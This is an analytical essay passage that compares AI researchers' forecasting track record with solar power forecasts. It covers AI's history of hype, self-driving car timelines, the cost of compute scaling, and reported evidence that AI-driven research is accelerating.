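AI researchers can't excuse a missed date as an energy agency can, by saying that its scenario was never meant as a prediction. A researcher who gave 2060 as an even-odds date was making a prediction, so if that date proves far too late, the fault lies in the researcher's judgement or information.

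The same difference also makes a wrong survey answer less blameworthy. For each new edition of the *Outlook*, its authors could compare their previous projections with actual installation figures. Survey respondents received no such correction, and most never answered the survey again, so their errors are weaker evidence of slow learning than the errors the *Outlook* repeated every year.

Some causes of the solar error also have no counterpart in a survey. A solar forecast can come out low because the modeller capped solar's share of the grid or assumed high financing costs, and a researcher answering a survey does neither. The two groups could share only a general habit, such as accepting a technology's latest level while discounting its growth. If the solar error came mainly from the models, it implies nothing about AI researchers. But the agency's separate market forecasts were also too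 low, which suggests that the models weren't the whole problem.

These institutional differences are roughly neutral overall. They make an AI researcher's answer a more direct test of judgement than a scenario, but a single answer can't show how the researcher's judgement changes after correction.

### Had AI experts learned to be cautious?

AI researchers had a long history of overly optimistic predictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a person could within twenty years. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s after systems failed to meet expectations. A researcher who knew this history had reason to distrust predictions of rapid progress.

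In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They found no evidence that experts' dates differed from those of non-experts, and recent predictions looked much like the ones that had already failed. Because the predicted date has stayed about twenty years away for six decades, it contains very little information about AI.

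Their data can't show that AI forecasters generally predict too early, though. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was necessarily too early. A 1970 prediction that it would arrive in 2100 might turn out to be decades too late, but nobody could have scored it by then.

More recently, self-driving cars arrived later than company leaders predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience them within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a fully driverless service to the general public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla didn't launch even a small paid service until 2025, with company staff in the cars. In 2026 Waymo sells driverless rides in several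 large American cities, but driverless cars still account for only a tiny share of the country's driving.

Brin was a few years early about access to self-driving cars and much too early if he meant widespread use. Cars could drive themselves in demonstrations long before companies could trust them without a person ready to take over. The same gap matters for METR's chart, which uses a 50% success rate that would be useless on a road. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than its whole current set contains. A researcher who had watched the robotaxi deadlines pass could reasonably expect a long delay between an impressive system and a dependable one.

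Caution about dependability matters less for the surveys' milestones, which were about when the best-funded labs could make something work. It also can't explain why the same respondents were too optimistic about AI in video games.

Solar has a history of hype, as AI does, so that history alone doesn't distinguish them. American forecasters in the 1970s expected far more solar capacity by 2000 than anyone built, and energy analysts in 2010 could have cited those failed forecasts as a reason for caution. But by then solar prices had been falling for decades since those forecasts, whereas AI researchers in 2016 had seen only about four years of rapid progress in deep learning. How much caution past overprediction justifies therefore depends on the length of the record since then.

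### Who pays for the growth?

Solar power can largely finance its own growth. A developer buys panels, sells the electricity and repays the lender, and each round of purchases helps make the next panels cheaper. If installations grow by 40% a year while costs fall by 10%, annual spending rises by 26%, a fast rate that an industry with paying customers can still sustain for many years.

The growth in AI computation before 2020 was much harder to sustain. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing about 11.5-fold a year. If the computation available per dollar doubled every two years, the cost of the largest training run had to rise about eightfold a year. Starting from an illustrative $10 million in 2018, a single run would have cost more than $360 billion by 2023. A researcher in 2018 who expected the trend to slow was therefore right, for a reason anyone could have checked with this arithmetic.

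Even at a slower pace, continued scaling depended on investors. They had to fund far more spending on each new model before knowing whether customers would want it, and AI companies had very little revenue from such models before 2020. Technical experts had no special insight into whether investors would do this. This somewhat weakens the charge that AI researchers underreacted, because some of what they failed to foresee was a funding decision.

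Cotra forecast AI spending fairly accurately in 2020, which makes the growth in spending a weaker excuse for forecasting errors. Cotra was much further off on algorithms, which AI researchers ought to understand best. Revenue has also begun to fund AI's growth, as electricity sales do for solar. Three leading AI companies reached a combined annual revenue rate of $30 billion by the end of 2025.

AI's dependence on spending is still a reason to expect its trend to be less stable than solar's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons (range 31–71%) and growing computation accounts for the rest. It reports that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. If computation stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, the doubling time would lengthen to about 285 days. Algorithmic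 progress would probably slow too, since researchers need computation to test their ideas.

AI systems can do research on AI, which gives AI progress a driver that solar lacks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

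If the estimate is right, even forecasters who extend the recent trend may predict too little, because of a feedback loop that has no precedent in solar power. The estimate is not evidence of poor forecasting by researchers surveyed before 2020, who could have imagined such a loop but had no measurements of one.
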